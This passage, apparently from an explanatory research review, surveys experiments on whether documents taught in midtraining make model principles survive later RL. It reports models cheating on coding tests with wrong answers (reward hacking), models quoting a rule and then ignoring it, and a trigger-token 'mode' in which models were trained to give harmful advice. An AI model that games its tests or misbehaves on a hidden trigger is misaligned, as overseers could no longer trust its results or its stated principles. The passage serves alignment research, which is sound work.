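Baines and colleagues also replaced this SFT with RL on assignments where both motives earned the reward, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. With SFT, the documents had raised charter-following by 34% compared with a control model, but with RL and no reasoning trace, they raised it by only 8%. When the model could reason first, the documents gave a moderate advantage that shrank slightly over 256 steps of RL.

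In its traces, the Gemma model often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew. This resembles the o4-mini traces that acknowledged a rule and put the task first. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Finding the lowest price may also be easier to learn than applying a charter, so the model could have learned to choose by price without any preference for profit.

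In another experiment, the later finetuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and the models learned those fully. For the two clauses the examples left out, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Developers of honesty training can't demonstrate every form of deception, so partial transfer like this would not reliably prevent the forms they leave out.

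Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. The charter is also a rather arbitrary procedure that can break ties by how many days a crew has waited since its last job. Rules against deception may hold up better because they come with reasons, which appear throughout the pretraining data.

*Shallow Beliefs* comes closer to capability RL with loopholes. The researchers first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped this would stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned once it learned to cheat. They then trained it with RL on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating.

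Before RL, the model endorsed the new belief and defended it when challenged. After RL, its misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs of a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The documents also made the model learn to cheat faster. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, in this case the link between cheating and being a bad AI. In a separate test, documents that tied reward hacking to particular ethical stances did affect the model after RL.

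Documents about honesty would mostly strengthen associations a model already has, so they may work better than documents defending cheating. But the experiment is another reason not to treat a model's stated principles as evidence of how it will behave after further training.

### Geodesic's plan to test starting points

Geodesic Research is preparing the experiment that both labs left out. It plans to give open models different midtraining documents and early SFT, then train them with the kind of agentic capability RL that companies use. Its main model, Nemotron 3 Super, has 120 billion parameters and is roughly as capable as o4-mini. The team wants to know which starting points keep a model from trying behaviors such as metagaming, and which make those behaviors harder to learn when training rewards them.

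The argument for teaching principles before RL is that misaligned habits may be hard to remove once a model has learned them in RL, and more advanced models might resist their removal. Geodesic Research also points out that Anthropic's study did not use RL that worked against the early training, and that Anthropic did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the study.

A first paper from the group, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), reports a narrower test. The researchers trained Nemotron on documents saying that AI systems may behave badly in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token, but behave well everywhere else. They then finetuned it to give harmful advice in that mode. Outside the mode, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents. The method also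 worked in RL that directly rewarded harmful advice. With the broadest set of documents, misbehaviour outside the mode stayed low in every run.

The protection was fragile, however. Telling the finetuned model that it was in "simulation mode", without using the invented token, raised harmful advice from 21% to 43%. The same method failed on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse. A simpler method, telling the model in its finetuning prompts that it is supposed to give bad advice, generally did at least as well. The RL models also answered without a reasoning trace, so the experiment could not show whether reasoning about honesty would survive.

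Geodesic's planned runs should show which starting points last longest, but they alone would not show that early teaching works better than a late correction. To test that, researchers would have to give one copy of a model its honesty training before capability RL and another copy the same training afterwards. A fair comparison would test both copies again after some further training, so that the late copy did not have an advantage just because its honesty training was more recent. It would also repeat the grader-belief test on each copy.
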